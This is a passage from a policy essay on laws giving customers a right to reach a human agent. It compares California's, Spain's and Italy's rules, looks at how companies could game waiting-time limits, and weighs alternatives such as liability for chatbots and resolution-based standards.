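A company could meet a waiting-time target by hiring greeters who only take a customer's name and transfer the customer to a second queue. If each call took one minute, five greeters could handle 200 requests an hour and answer more than 99% of them within three minutes. The company would appear to have met the target with five people instead of 24, but the greeters wouldn't have solved any customer's problem.

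Both laws make this harder. California limits the total time on hold after the first answer to an hour, and Spain lets customers ask for a supervisor. Neither requires the first person to be able to fix anything. In June the coalition asked whether the 15-minute limit applied to reaching any live representative or one with the right skills, such as a fraud specialist. The final act defines an agent as someone who provides customer service or support, so a generalist seems to be enough.

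Requiring a specialist would close this loophole, but it would be expensive. If the company split its 200 requests an hour evenly among ten specialist teams, each team would get 20 and need five agents to meet the three-minute target, for a total of 50 agents instead of 24. With a 15-minute limit, the company would need 30 instead of 22. A cheaper rule would let a generalist answer first, but would require that person to settle common problems up to a set amount and would count the wait for a specialist separately.

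Companies can also close the routes that have time limits. Gartner (2024) reported that some organisations were experimenting with hiding or shutting down the channels through which customers reach staff. California's 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests sent by email or web form, so a company might close its phone line and live chat and leave only a form. This would be legally risky, because the exemption for companies without phones requires them to let customers "promptly connect" with an agent. A court might well decide that a form answered two days later doesn't qualify.

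Shorter opening hours are a subtler option. Suppose a small company gets 200 requests spread over a ten-hour day. It needs five agents for ten hours, or 50 hours of paid work. If it opens for only five hours and everyone still calls, it gets 40 requests an hour and needs seven agents, or 35 paid hours. It saves 30% of the paid hours and turns away only the people who work during those five hours.

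The June version of AB 1609 tied the duty to the hours when a company's customer service, administrative or managerial functions were operating. The final act mentions only customer service, so a company that shortens its service hours might also shorten the hours when customers have the right to reach a human. The act also says that regular hours include ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven. A prosecutor could argue that this sets a minimum, but the wording is unclear. Spain avoids the problem by linking service hours to the hours when customers can buy.

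CX Foundation (2026), a website about customer service, expects some companies to try technical tricks, such as disguising the number a call comes from or routing it through an American entity. These tricks would matter most under a law whose requirements depend on where the agent is, like the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act. CX Foundation also expects regulation to be hardest on companies that cut costs by aggressively keeping customers in automated systems. Supporters of a right to reach a human would probably count that as a benefit.

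### What Italy's rules can and can't tell us

Italy has long required energy companies to meet standards for their call centres. The current rules from its energy regulator, ARERA (2026), cover phone menus, average waits and service levels. The regulator has also tried publicity, publishing a ranking of energy suppliers every six months. Blitz Quotidiano reported on the ranking for the second half of 2010, which covered 32 suppliers. They earned points for short waits, available phone lines, clear answers, courtesy and solving problems quickly.

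Some Italian companies now publish their waiting times under a separate order. Enegan's *Resoconti qualità dei servizi di call center per l'assistenza ai clienti* gives an average wait of 148 seconds to reach a person between August and December 2025. The average includes only calls that an operator answered, so it leaves out someone who gave up after 20 minutes.

Italy also sets deadlines for solving certain problems. Plenitude's *Standard di qualità commerciale della vendita di energia elettrica e di gas* lists 30 days for a reasoned reply to a written complaint, 60 days to correct most bills and 15 days to correct a double bill. Dolomiti Energia's *Mercato Libero Energia Elettrica Livelli Servizio 2023* reports that the supplier corrected 98% of household bills on time and paid compensation once. The supplier answered 89% of households' written questions on time, below the 95% standard,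 which carried no compensation.

Dolomiti had 60 days to correct a bill and 30 to answer a question, and took about 23 and 21 days on average. The longer deadline for corrections probably explains most of the difference in how often it met the two deadlines. The sample is also very small, since the 98% fits a single late correction out of 52. These figures are therefore weak evidence that companies keep deadlines when missing them costs money.

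The published results don't show whether rules like these reduced waits or complaints, because they include no figures from before the rules began or from similar companies that didn't have to follow them. Enegan might have averaged 148 seconds without the rule. Brazil's decision to drop its 60-second limit doesn't settle the question either, because a government can drop a limit for many reasons besides its failing to work.

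Italy's experience shows that companies can measure and publish waiting times without great difficulty, which makes the lack of a record-keeping requirement in California's law harder to justify. It also suggests that Spain's audits should count customers who hang up. Otherwise, companies whose callers give up soonest may report the best results.

### Other ways to protect customers

One alternative is to hold companies liable for what their bots say, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. This gives companies a reason to check their bots' answers, and it costs careful companies little. It can also compensate customers who relied on a false promise. But it does nothing for customers like Amy Pollick. The bot she used made no false statement about her money, but it never connected her to a human. Few people will sue over a £40 parcel. Companies might also respond by making their bots vaguer,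 so that a question about refunds gets only a link to the refund policy.

Callbacks are cheap because they move work from busy hours to quiet ones, and customers don't have to wait on hold. They work well for a billing question but are less useful to someone whose account is being emptied by a thief, or to a warehouse worker who can't answer the phone during a shift. A company could also call once, get no answer and mark the request closed. A good rule would require companies to let customers choose the time, try a second time if the first call fails, and offer text to people who can't easily use the phone.

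Some companies could charge for human support, so that customers who never call wouldn't have to share the cost. This seems fair when someone wants a lesson in how to use their new phone. It is much less fair when the company has made a mistake, because the customer then pays to have it corrected. Charging also creates a bad incentive. If a call costs the company $3.60 and it charges $5, it earns $1.40 each time its bot fails and the customer pays for a call. The company could refund the fee whenever it was at fault, but it would then be the one deciding whether it was at fault.

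The Reason Foundation prefers a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or a machine. This improves on a time limit because it gives companies credit for building an excellent AI agent. A published resolution rate would also expose the company with five greeters. However, Reason's objection about missing data applies even more strongly here, since waiting times are much easier to record than solved problems. Companies would be tempted to count every closed chat as a success, so an outside body would have to contact a random sample of customers, including those who gave up, and compare similar problems across companies. Even then, a company could resolve 90% of problems overall while its system fails nearly everyone who stammers.

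A duty to resolve certain problems within a set time is more useful to an individual customer. Spain's new law includes a version of this duty for complaints, and California's food delivery law guarantees a refund for an order that never arrives. The company can use an AI agent, a person or both, but hiring people who only greet customers doesn't help it comply. The duty works best where the right outcome is clear, such as when a customer is billed twice. When the facts are disputed, a company can "resolve" a complaint on time by refusing it, so the customer still needs somewhere to appeal. Automatic compensation for missed deadlines would help people like Greg, who wouldn't pursue a claim.

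Deadlines of days or weeks are too slow for emergencies, though. A customer who can't pay the rent on Friday needs a person who can act that afternoon. A law could require that for frozen accounts, fraud and loss of an essential service without requiring it for every question about a parcel. Companies would then have fewer urgent calls to staff for, but they would need a way to recognise them. If they left that to the bot, some of the people in most trouble would get stuck again, so customers would have to be able to declare an emergency themselves. Some would exaggerate to skip the queue, and companies would have to accept some of that.
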